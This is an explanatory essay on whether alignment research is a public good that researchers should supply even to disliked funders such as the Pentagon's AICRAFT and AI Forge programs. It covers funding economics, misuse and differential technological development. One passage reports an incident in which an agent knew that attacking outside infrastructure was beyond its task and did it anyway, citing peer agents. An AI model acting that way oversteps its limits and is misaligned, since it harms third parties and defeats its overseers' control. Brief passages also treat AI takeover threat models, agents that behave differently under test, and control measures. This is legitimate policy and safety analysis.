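# Alignment research as a public good when powerful AI is likely to be built anyway

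## The argument for taking part, premise by premise

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend, and on checking whether they do. Some researchers refuse to do this work for a company or government whose conduct they object to. Critics of these refusals argue that powerful AI will be built whether or not the researchers take part, so refusing doesn't prevent it and only leaves the resulting systems less well aligned. They add that alignment research is a public good, roughly something that benefits people who never paid for it. They conclude that withholding it is a mistake even for someone who dislikes the institution that wants it.

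### The dispute over AICRAFT

A dispute of this kind arose in the spring of 2026 over money that AE Studio received from DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds speculative research. AE Studio is a self-funded firm of about 150 people that does commercial software work alongside alignment research. Its project, AICRAFT, offered six places, each giving an alignment researcher a professional engineering team for two weeks. The most promising trial might continue for another three months. Each researcher would spend about four hours on the trial and receive a $1,000 stipend, while the engineers ran the experiments. AE Studio suspected that people in the field have more ideas than time to test them, and it asked for risky ones that no employer or grant-maker was likely to back. It also hoped that good results would persuade the government to spend much more on alignment.

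The science journalist Mordechai Rorvig objected that a military was the wrong partner. He considers militaries about the worst actors for misuse, because they want AI that is dangerous by design. He compared the announcement to an oil company recruiting help with greener drilling at an environmental conference. He argued that faithfully doing what an army wants does not make a system safe, because it would also need firm moral principles, such as a commitment to peace and to lawful conduct. He accused the United States of breaking international law in Iran and Venezuela at the time, and DARPA of playing a part in it.

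A defender of the project replied that AICRAFT was basic research. The Pentagon sorts its research budget by stage. Category 6.1 is the earliest, and 6.2 and 6.3 cover more applied work. AICRAFT's money came from 6.1, which the defender compared to ordinary academic grants from the National Science Foundation.

The official definition, which the National Academies' *U.S. Army Futures Command Research Program Realignment* (2022) reprints, supports about half of this. Under it, basic research has no specific product or process in mind, but it must relate to long-term national security needs and may lead to new military capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the three categories together as the pool of knowledge for future military systems. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Department of Defense Basic Research* (2005) rejected the absence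 of a specific application as a useful test for distinguishing basic from applied research.

AE Studio's own pitch also pointed toward military use. Armed forces cannot field systems that hide their aims or become erratic in unfamiliar conditions, so the firm expected military demand to drive alignment research. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post about another DARPA program, is more explicit, expressing the hope that alignment research "gets deployed into government and military applications". Calling the work "basic research" may satisfy someone who refuses to build weapons, but it does little for someone who, like Rorvig, objects to the customer.

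Another commenter objected to refusal itself, arguing that AI development continues under competitive pressure whether or not alignment researchers take part, and that opting out "just weakens alignment properties" in systems that are deployed anyway. On this view, if every alignment researcher refused money from the Department of War (the Pentagon's secondary official name since September 2025), the department would keep building AI with the remaining talent, and that AI would be less well aligned. The commenter saw Rorvig's moral principles as a wish rather than a technical proposal, and refusal as a way of feeling morally clean.

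The commenter also claimed that the department has a stronger incentive than commercial AI companies to solve alignment, since it cannot deploy a system with hidden objectives. The department's orders count against this claim. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and to get the newest commercial models to its personnel within 30 days of public release. A later strategy, which covers warships and Marine units, repeats the trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. This is good evidence that the department will press ahead with AI, and it gives little reason to expect the department to wait for alignment researchers to finish. The department's haste may make it the customer that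 most needs alignment work done by others, provided that it uses that work.

### Alignment, capabilities and frontier developers

Part of the quarrel comes from the word "alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three things that researchers mean by it:

- Task reliability: the system does what people want it to do.
- Social judiciousness: the system, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen harmful social trends. Harm from powerful people who use it for their own ends counts here.
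- Takeover avoidance: a highly capable future system does not pursue goals that conflict with human interests, perhaps hiding them until nobody can interfere.

AE Studio's remarks about dependable military equipment concern task reliability, and its remarks about hidden objectives concern takeover avoidance. Rorvig is mostly talking about social judiciousness. An autonomous weapon that hits exactly the targets its commanders choose succeeds at task reliability but may be a catastrophe by Rorvig's standard. Even if "alignment" means only that a system follows the intentions of its designers or users, Rorvig can still object that aligning a particular system for a particular user does more harm than good.

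A system's capabilities are what it can do, whether or not it does what anyone wants. Its alignment properties are whether the finished system follows intent, deceives, cheats on tasks or pursues hidden aims. For example, a model that can find security flaws in software has that capability even if it keeps quiet about them, but whether it reports them to the software's owner is one of its alignment properties.

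A frontier developer is a company or state body that builds the most capable AI systems of its time, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. California's law on such companies, SB 53, defines them by computing power. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a frontier developer is an entity that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. The law firm ZwillGen gives the threshold for such a model as more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training.

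The Department of War looks more like a customer than a frontier developer. Its strategy is largely about acquiring commercial models quickly, and the Congressional Research Service notes its growing reliance on private-sector technology. The commenter writes that the department will "build them anyway", but the models' alignment properties are mostly the work of people at a handful of companies, who trained the models before the department received them.

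### The premises

With the terms in place, the commenter's case for taking part comes apart into five premises and a conclusion.

1. Developers will build powerful AI whether or not the refusers take part.
2. The alignment properties of that AI depend on who works on it.
3. Whoever replaces the refusers will do this work less well.
4. The benefits of the work reach people who did not pay for it.
5. The work does less harm than good.

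Therefore, refusing makes things worse.

A little notation shows which premises carry the weight. Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to take a place on a project. Let A be the value of the alignment work if she accepts, and A′ its value if she declines and somebody else, or nobody, fills the place. Let r be the share of the difference that survives into the systems people end up using. Let H and H′ be the harm that the project does in the two cases, on the same scale. Taking part then beats declining by

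r × (A − A′) − (H − H′)

and the argument amounts to the claim that this number is positive.

The conclusion fails if any one of premises 2, 3 and 5 is false. If premise 2 is false, because managers ignore the researchers' findings or because the release schedule decides everything, then r is zero and her work changes no system. If premise 3 is false, because an equally good colleague takes the place, then A equals A′ and declining again loses nothing. But that colleague will probably do the same harm, so H equals H′ and the refusal protects nobody. If premise 5 is false, the harm may outweigh the benefit, and declining is then the better choice as long as the replacement does less harm.

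AE Studio wanted AICRAFT to test ideas that would otherwise go untested. If a researcher with such an idea doesn't apply, another applicant takes the place and the engineers test a different idea. Whether the field loses on balance depends on how good that replacement, the seventh-best application, was.

Alignment research could also do harm. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists have replaced established safety methods with ill-defined substitutes, and that this has sped up military adoption while lowering the safety thresholds that military systems must meet. If that is right, an alignment project might help get a system deployed before it is ready by making it look safe. The paper criticizes the misuse of safety language, not alignment research as such, so it is better evidence that premise 5 could fail than that it does fail for AICRAFT.

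In *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, AE Studio's chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt (2025), collects ten examples of alignment-related techniques that also improved model performance, and offers them as a reason for governments and companies to invest. Someone who fears stronger AI, or stronger armies, would count these performance gains as harms. The examples also give a reason to doubt premise 3. If alignment work improves a product, the developer has its own reasons to hire people for it, and is less likely to leave a job unfilled when someone refuses it. That incentive is weaker for failures that customers never notice, such as a system that behaves well only when observed.

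Premise 1 plays a different role from the rest. It removes the best reason for staying out, which is that refusal might delay or prevent a dangerous system, but it does not show that taking part does any good. Rosenblatt asserts it by quoting David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, who said slowing AI down would be "like ordering the tides to stop". The premise's plausibility depends heavily on who refuses. It is close to obvious that one researcher cannot stop a frontier developer. But in the commenter's thought experiment all alignment researchers refuse at once, and it is much harder to know what a developer or a government would do then.

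Premise 4 is that alignment research is a public good. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes research on managing AI's risks as often an area of mutual interest even among rivals, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. It urges companies and countries to collaborate on this research for the global public good. This is a reason for somebody to fund the research, but not a reason to do it for the Department of War or Google. If anything, it weakens the case for working for the department, which can read openly published results even if the author works at a university.

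### Three kinds of abstaining

"Opting out" can mean leaving alignment research altogether, leaving a developer while continuing the research elsewhere, or refusing a single funder or customer. The formula above omits the value of what the researcher does instead, which depends on the kind of opting out. If that value is E, taking part is the better choice only when r × (A − A′) − (H − H′) is larger than E.

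For someone who quits alignment research to do something unrelated, E contains no alignment work at all. Everything she would have contributed, at any institution, is gone, and a small pool of specialists is smaller by one. The argument is at its strongest here. It still depends on her work having mattered and on nobody equally good stepping in, but it does not have to compete with the same research under another roof. (If she leaves for work that does a lot of good in some other way, E may be large all the same.)

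A researcher who leaves a developer may still work on alignment elsewhere. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026), the alignment researcher Alex Turner explained that he had resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon, which he described as handing over the company's AI with no restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Google loses a researcher when someone resigns like this, but the field does only if he finds nowhere else to work or if outsiders cannot do his kind of work. Some alignment research does need a developer's unreleased models and enormous computing power, and for that research the argument for taking part still largely holds. NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported a similar departure from outside alignment research. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware at OpenAI, quit over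 its own Pentagon agreement and said she would go on working on "responsible physical AI".

Of the ways to abstain, refusing one funder or customer gives up the least. A researcher who turns down AICRAFT can run the same experiment on a charitable grant, if she can get one, and publish the result. Companies can do this too, as Anthropic did when it would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The refuser loses whatever that funder alone can supply. Refusing AICRAFT means losing two weeks of engineers' time. Refusing AI Forge could mean losing much more, because DARPA (2026) plans to use that program to give university researchers access to frontier-scale computing power and models.

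The commenter's reply overlooks this distinction. Its thought experiment is about researchers who refuse one department's money, the mildest kind of abstaining, but its conclusion would fit researchers who had left the field entirely. Rorvig asked that an AI safety forum not welcome a military's request for proposals, not that anyone stop doing alignment research.

It can be hard to tell which kind of abstaining a resignation is. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote in a public letter that the world was "in peril". Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* does not indicate whether he meant to leave the field or only the company. Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September over the danger of human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a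 surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days, which the heads of frontier developers added to by calling for a slowdown. If a resignation can help bring that about, E includes more than the research a person does next.

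## What a public good is, and whether alignment research is one

Premise 4 of the argument, that the benefits of alignment research reach people who did not pay for it, draws on the concept of a public good. In economics, the term has a narrow meaning: a good is public if it passes two tests, whether or not it benefits the public or a government provides it.

A public good is non-rival and non-excludable. Non-rival means that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. A weather forecast is non-rival because a million people can read it as easily as one, whereas a sandwich is gone once someone eats it. Non-excludable means that nobody can keep people from using the good, even if they refuse to pay. Street lighting is non-excludable because a city can't withhold it from pedestrians who haven't paid their taxes. A forecast behind a paywall is excludable.

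Paul Samuelson (1954), in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*, put non-rivalry into mathematical form, and later economists added the test of exclusion. He also worked out how much of a non-rival good a society should buy. A sandwich benefits one person, so its buyer only has to compare her own benefit with the price. Everybody enjoys the same unit of a non-rival good at once, so the benefits add up, and the right amount is the one at which

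b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = c

where b₁ is what one more unit is worth to the first person, b₂ what it is worth to the second, and so on, and c is what the unit costs. Someone buying for herself ignores every term but her own, so she stops much sooner. If she expects other people to buy the good, she may not pay at all, which economists call free riding.

The two tests together give four kinds of good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) illustrates them with international examples. The table adds an example from alignment research for each kind.

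| | An owner can shut people out | Nobody can shut people out |
|---|---|---|
| **Use leaves less for others** | Private good: an oil reserve; a researcher's working week | Common good: fish in the ocean; free computing time, open to all until it runs out |
| **Use leaves as much for others** | Club good: a satellite network; an unpublished method | Public good: a stable climate; a published finding |

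### Applying the tests to alignment research

Suppose a researcher discovers how to detect a model's hidden aims and posts the paper and code online. A company in California can use the method without leaving less of it for a laboratory in Beijing, and the researcher can't take it back from either. The finding is therefore a public good. Using it may still require skilled staff, a lot of computing power and access to the inside of a large model, and whoever controls these can refuse to share them. As a result, far fewer people can use the method than can read the paper.

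If a company had made the discovery and kept it quiet, the method would be a club good, because all the company's engineers could use it at once but its competitors couldn't. Blomquist and colleagues expect such barriers to be temporary, because AI safety researchers have usually posted their papers and code openly and good techniques end up influencing the whole field. But rivalry could change that habit. They also point out that a country may keep safety tools private to protect a technological lead, even when sharing them would make everyone safer.

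Researchers' time and computing power are private goods. AICRAFT had six places, and an engineer who spends two weeks on one idea can't spend them on another. In the dispute over refusal, this means that a researcher who turns AICRAFT down is withholding her time, which is hers to allocate. The research she produces is a public good if somebody publishes it.

A world where AI systems are safe is also a public good. One person's safety from a runaway system doesn't reduce anyone else's, and nobody can restrict it to paying customers. Blomquist and colleagues treat this safety as the core public good, and methods, standards and testing tools as means of providing it. Those means may be private or club goods. So published alignment findings are a public good, but most of what goes into them is not. Alignment research is also a means of providing a safe world, rather than the safe world itself.

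Blomquist and colleagues also describe safety-capability entanglement, in which some safety measures make systems more capable and some work only with highly capable systems. A government that would otherwise share a safety method might hesitate if the method would also strengthen a rival's military. Similarly, when alignment work improves a company's product, the company has a reason to pay for the work but also a reason to keep the method secret. Research done for commercial reasons can therefore become a club good instead of a public good.

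### Best shots and weakest links

Public goods also differ in how people's contributions combine. In the simplest case, the contributions add up, as donations to a flood relief fund do. Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) describes the two other cases named in its title.

Jack Hirshleifer imagined a round island where each resident owns a slice of land running down to the sea and builds the seawall along their own stretch of coast. The water comes in where the wall is lowest, so everyone's protection equals the smallest contribution, min(x₁, …, xₙ). This makes the seawall a weakest-link good. He also imagined several missile batteries around a city, all firing at one incoming warhead. The city survives if any battery hits the warhead, and near misses don't help, so protection equals the largest contribution, max(x₁, …, xₙ). This makes the missile defense a best-shot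 good.

The incentives also differ. An islander who skimps floods his own house too, so he has good reason to build as high as his neighbors, but no higher. With a best-shot good, everyone can leave the effort to the person most likely to succeed. Hirshleifer found that voluntary effort falls short by less for weakest-link goods, and by more for best-shot goods, than for goods whose contributions add up.

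A discovery in alignment is close to a best-shot good. If three laboratories look for ways to detect hidden aims and their methods catch 30, 50 and 90 percent of cases, everyone can adopt the best method once it is public. The other two methods then add little beyond what the best laboratory learned from them. AE Studio explains its strategy similarly. It backs many neglected approaches because, although each may have only a small chance of being the one that matters, enough of them together make a success much more likely. If 50 independent ideas each had a 2 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent.

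Safety in the world at large is closer to a weakest-link good. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 2 out of 10, and any one of them can release a system that does enormous damage. The world is then about as safe as the lowest score, 2. A breakthrough that raises the leader from 9 to 10 makes almost no difference to the world's safety, but it might help a great deal if the least safe developer adopted it.

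The fit is imperfect. A careless developer with a weak model endangers few people, and well-aligned systems might help contain a badly aligned one. The minimum can also overstate safety. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment does not generally compose: systems that each do what their users want may collectively cause harm when they compete and react to one another. If so, five perfect scores wouldn't guarantee a safe world. He also recounts the evaluator METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope of its task, but carried on because the task was otherwise impossible and its "peers" were doing it.

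The best-shot part of the case gives someone no reason to work for an institution she dislikes, such as the Pentagon, because a discovery is worth the same wherever she makes it. The weakest-link part may give her a reason, because raising the standards of a careless developer or customer is worth more than raising those of a careful one, and the work may have to happen on the careless one's premises. But the careless institution has to want the help. In Blomquist and colleagues' examples, accidents and regulation did much to raise minimum standards. Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, led to domestic safety improvements and eventually contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety standards also spread from local and national rules.

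### Why nobody pays, and when somebody does

A research program can be worth far more than it costs and still go unfunded. Suppose a program costs $10 million, and its results would be worth $4 million to each of five developers and $100 million to the public. The total benefit would be $120 million, but a developer that paid for the program alone would lose $6 million, so none would fund it. No member of the public would pay for it either, because the $100 million is spread across 100 million people, and each would gain only a dollar.

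Three developers could split the cost, each paying $3.33 million and coming out $0.67 million ahead. But each would rather be one of the two that stay out and gain the full $4 million without paying, so they may well fail to agree. A tax of ten cents per person would raise the money.

If one of the five developers gained $12 million instead of $4 million, perhaps because its customers won't buy an unreliable product, it would pay the $10 million itself and come out $2 million ahead, and everyone else would get the results free. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" when some member has enough at stake to provide the good whatever the others do, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might sometimes play this role in AI safety. The research is still a public good, but a government that funds what the developer would have paid for anyway gets no additional research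 for its $10 million, unless the developer spends the saving on more.

A developer that profits from alignment research may still do too little of it. Suppose a further stage of the program would cost another $10 million and bring the developer $3 million and the public $60 million. The developer will stop before that stage, and a government should pay for it. The developer may also have reason to keep its results secret. If $5 million of its $12 million gain comes from having a method its rivals lack, publication would cut the gain to $7 million, which is less than the program costs, so it will do the research only if it can keep the method secret. The public then gets safer products from one company but no published method, and a funder who wanted the method would have to pay for its release.

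Alignment research contains both kinds of project, and people who promote it disagree about the mix. AE Studio believes that alignment will last as systems improve only if it also makes them more capable, because each round of improvement would otherwise remove it. If that is right, developers will eventually want this kind of alignment for their own reasons, and it would need outside money mainly at the start, while nobody knows which ideas will work.

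DARPA makes the opposite assumption about the problems it lists in *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university applicants. It says they "lack immediate commercial payoff", so private industry doesn't focus on them and they remain underfunded. DARPA plans to complement commercial research and reduce the risk of these projects until companies find them worth investing in. In terms of the example, it would pay for the early work and bring the remaining cost below what a developer stands to gain.

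The list only partly supports DARPA's claim of market failure. One problem on it is that AI agents can recognize a test and behave differently during it. Another is how to make a model notice the limits of its competence and ask a person for guidance. Any company that sells agents to banks or hospitals has a commercial reason to solve both. Other problems are more specific to the military, such as keeping an agent from leaking information between classification levels. The claim is more convincing for these, but fewer people benefit from solving them.

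### How much a society should spend

The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers how much spending would be enough if the market provides too little. The paper starts from the value that governments already put on safety. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's economic output per person. Jones also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid pandemic, when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

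His model treats society as one person choosing between consumption now and a lower chance of extinction later. At the best level of spending,

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With deliberately low values, η = 0.01, δ = 1 percent and V = 180, the right side comes to 1.8 percent.

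The full model gives larger figures. In its central case, where the risk is 1 percent and unlimited spending could remove half of it, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In 33 percent of them it was zero, either because the risk was tiny or because spending did little to reduce it. Hardly any runs fell between zero and 1 percent.

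The conclusion therefore depends on how well the spending works, which nobody has measured. Jones assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove between 0 and 99 percent of the removable risk, with every value in that range equally likely. Jones told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give the exact right number.

The estimate also covers more than alignment research. Jones includes the danger that somebody uses AI to design a virus, which calls for other precautions too. He also takes premise 1 for granted by assuming that AI will be developed, so his model leaves out the option of not building it.

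Even so, his low figures far exceed actual budgets. One percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year. These results don't depend on concern for distant generations, since the main version of the model gives future people no weight. Shulman and Thornley's *Longtermism's Limited Role* likewise argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI, and spend the proceeds on safety research. Such a tax would make developers pay toward a good that none of them would fund alone.

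### What public funders do

The Alignment Project is an international fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and has grown to £27 million. One percent of American GDP is several thousand times that amount. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101, and funded 60, or about one in thirteen. The number of applications shows that many people want to do this work outside the large AI companies. The low acceptance rate doesn't prove that money is the bottleneck, because the rejected applications may have been weak.

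The grants fund varied work. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in plain language that people can inspect. A group around the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make the outcome of training easier to predict. They will also test whether a technical change makes training faster and improves performance, so even work funded as alignment research may also advance capabilities.

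The fund has support from the British, Canadian and Australian governments, from philanthropies, and from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. The companies' support looks a little like the example of the three developers who split the bill, although the companies may also value the publicity. The fund is an alternative for researchers who refuse military money, but it is less useful to those who refuse money from OpenAI.

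AI Forge, DARPA's larger venture, brings companies, universities and government agencies into one forum. On the program's web page, DARPA describes the research as "pre-competitive", meaning that it comes early enough for rival companies to share it. The program's first call for information received nearly 130 responses. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, which runs the program's online platform, lists the terms. Only American universities and military academies may apply, each with one proposal per round. Projects last 12 months, and the first round capped budgets at $1.5 million. Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify the code. AI Forge thus provides private goods, money and computing power, only to a select group so that the group will produce a public good.

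AICRAFT's terms were less clear. AE Studio promised each researcher a final report with documented results. A reader of the announcement then asked about the terms that determine whether AICRAFT produces a public good: who would own the code and data, whether the intellectual property would belong to AE Studio, the researcher or the government, and what it would take to publish.

American policy favors publishing fundamental research. National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985, defines this as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and it keeps those results free of restrictions as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government is supposed to classify the work. A 2010 Defense Department memorandum counts work paid for from the 6.1 budget category as fundamental, whether a university or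 a company does it. AICRAFT's money came from that category, so its researchers have a good claim to be free to publish.

Researchers who are free to publish their results don't have to, and that freedom doesn't determine who owns the results. MIT's *13.1 Intellectual Property* explains that under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities own the patentable inventions that come out of their federally funded research, and that federal regulations require the government to receive rights to the software and data. The act also covers small businesses. In AICRAFT, the researcher supplies the idea and AE Studio's engineers write the code under a contract between the two, so ownership of a result depends largely on who invented what and how the contract is worded.

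Whether the researcher or the firm owns a result, the government will normally keep a right to use it. If neither publishes, AICRAFT's product is a club good, available to the Pentagon but not to the public. Before the two weeks begin, an applicant who cares about the public-good argument should get written permission to publish the code and data.

### A good for whom?

Textbooks usually illustrate public goods with national defense. An army protects every citizen, including those who evade taxes, but it may threaten people in neighboring countries. The economic term doesn't specify which public benefits. AE Studio calls alignment "a national asset" and promises that the nation that fields aligned AI will get AI it can trust with its missions. A rival nation that believed this could be alarmed by it.

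If a system is aligned when it follows the intentions of its designers or users, better alignment serves those intentions, whatever they are. A method for steering a model works regardless of who chooses the model's goals. Großmann asks what a system should be aligned to, given that human values differ between people, conflict, change over time and may change further under the influence of AI.

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. Developers control what a model tells people by filtering the text it learns from, training it afterward to prefer some answers to others, and adding hidden instructions and automatic filters once it is in use. Ball and Hackemann find political censorship or manipulation at all three stages.

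Chinese companies remove politically sensitive material from their training data. Censorship also affects Western models, because they are trained on Chinese text it has already shaped, and some avoid the same subjects when questioned in Simplified Chinese. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists also saw a Chinese chatbot replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it.

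Their American example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. Musk publicly promised to fix answers he disagreed with, and the model later promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa. The changes apparently came through its hidden instructions. Some misfired, leading Grok to praise Hitler and produce antisemitic replies.

Admittedly, these cases needed little advanced research. Editing a hidden instruction takes almost no effort, and a government can ban a foreign model, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. But in the Grok episode, crude steering produced failures that everybody noticed. With more precise steering, Musk might have got the political slant without the praise of Hitler, and far fewer people would have known that anyone had interfered.

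A researcher can't easily escape this objection by choosing a different employer, because published methods are non-excludable. A method that is available to a poor university is also available to the Pentagon and to a censor in Beijing. A researcher who turns the Pentagon down withholds only her time, her advice and any work she would have done to fit the method to military systems, which are private goods. That may be a lot, but someone whose main fear is misuse has to think about which methods she develops as well as whom she develops them for.

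Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, extend the worry to AGI, which they define as AI superior to humans in virtually all mental abilities. If such a system is aligned, whoever controls it could use it to dominate everyone else. This danger requires a fair degree of alignment, because a would-be dictator can't carry out a plan with a system that pursues its own. They conclude that many current alignment techniques, and likely improvements to them, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

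Neither pair of authors wants alignment research to stop. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think misaligned AGI could be just as catastrophic. The argument is that power and resources are useful for nearly any goal, so a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to take control from humans. They consider the objection that most goals require only a moderate amount of power, so a takeover would be pointless. They answer that developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, and that a takeover might take little effort for a sufficiently superior system. They call the argument credible but leave open whether it is sound. If it is, stopping alignment research to avoid one danger would increase the risk of an AI takeover.

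Ball and Hackemann give more immediate reasons: reported suicides linked to chatbots with poor or missing safeguards, and the help that an unprotected model could give criminals and terrorists. They add that the stakes rise as systems act with less supervision. Großmann thinks the alignment problem has no general solution but still considers alignment an important form of risk control.

The two papers differ on remedies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some alignment work need not increase misuse, and they recommend robustness, AI control and above all good governance. Robustness means, among other things, that users can't trick a model into breaking its rules, and control includes containing a system that might be misaligned. These two measures keep a powerful model out of the hands of outside criminals, but they don't restrain the government or company that writes the rules. Ball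 and Hackemann report a libertarian argument that the tricks are valuable in a repressive country because they get people past the censor, much as a virtual private network does, so a more robust model is worse for dissidents there.

Their own proposals include competition between models, so that no single provider decides what everyone can learn, and standard tests that would let outsiders find out, without the developer's cooperation, what a model suppresses. Work on such tests is also alignment research, but it checks systems instead of steering them, and it seems less useful to a censor. Still, a regulator that already collects tens of thousands of test questions could use a better test to make sure that the censorship works.

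## Differential technological development and the side effects of alignment research

Premise 5 of the argument for taking part was that alignment research does more good than harm. This could be false because of misuse, or because the research makes dangerous AI arrive sooner. A model that follows instructions more reliably is a better product, and the money it earns helps pay for a stronger model. Differential technological development (DTD) is the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Under DTD, the question is whether the added safety is worth the lost time.

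### Why the order matters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because no ban can be fully enforced in a world of many independent governments. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single violation could be fatal if the banned technology is a self-replicating machine that could destroy the biosphere. People can still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. Bostrom therefore advised delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while holding back biological weapons.

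Bostrom argued more generally in *Superintelligence* (2014) that it matters "not only whether a technology is developed, but also when", by whom and in what circumstances, and that funders can change all of these by giving or withholding money.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg grants for the sake of argument that every important technology will eventually arrive, and shows that the order still matters. If Europeans had invented vaccines before they began crossing oceans, the New World might have escaped its massive pandemics. If space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, humanity might have had settlements beyond Earth by the time it could destroy itself. Order also matters in encryption today, because quantum computers will eventually be able to crack nearly all the codes now in use. Google, the US National Security Agency and others are hurrying to put new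 codes in place, which does nothing to stop quantum computers and only has to be done before they can crack the old codes.

Under DTD, alignment researchers can therefore do useful work even if premise 1 is true and powerful AI is coming regardless. By this standard, though, research isn't useful if it speeds up the danger as much as the protection.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, brought the idea into mainstream innovation policy, using low-emission energy as their model. In a summary of the paper, Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of protective technology:

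- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Sandberg's examples include carbon capture at a power plant and the electronic locks on nuclear weapons. An alignment method that stops a model from deceiving its users belongs here.
- Defensive technologies reduce the danger and leave the risky technology as it is. The new encryption is one. Software without security holes would be another, since it protects a hospital from an AI hacker whoever built the hacker.
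- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits at less risk, as solar power does for coal. An AI system that only answers questions might sometimes substitute for one that acts on its own.

Most alignment research aims at safety technology, which protects people only from the systems it is built into. Defensive technology doesn't need the cooperation of the developer it guards against, so someone who won't work for that developer can build it elsewhere with little loss. Alignment methods, by contrast, may need the developer's models and consent.

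Sandberg adds that there is reason for optimism about protective technology, because it needs only one willing funder. The same effect is harmful in the unilateralist's curse, where many people could each release something dangerous and it takes only one who misjudges the danger. If ten funders each had an independent 20 percent chance of backing a project, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. A researcher who turned down one of the ten would still have about an 87 percent chance of funding.

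### Telling protection from danger

DTD is useful only if people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) doubts that they can do this reliably for new technologies. His most telling example is Bostrom's original 2002 paper, which recommended getting superintelligence early. Bostrom reasoned that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that it could meanwhile help with other threats, such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count building superintelligence as DTD. More people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about AI in 2002, and he wonders whether what counts as DTD simply depends on what people fear at the time.

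Nielsen's other examples are also hard to classify as defensive or offensive. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or help a company or government dominate them. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call these interfaces "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive. He thinks some cases are clear, such as flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft, which reduce risk. For research whose effects are further off, he wants independent people to keep re-evaluating whether it is defensive or offensive.

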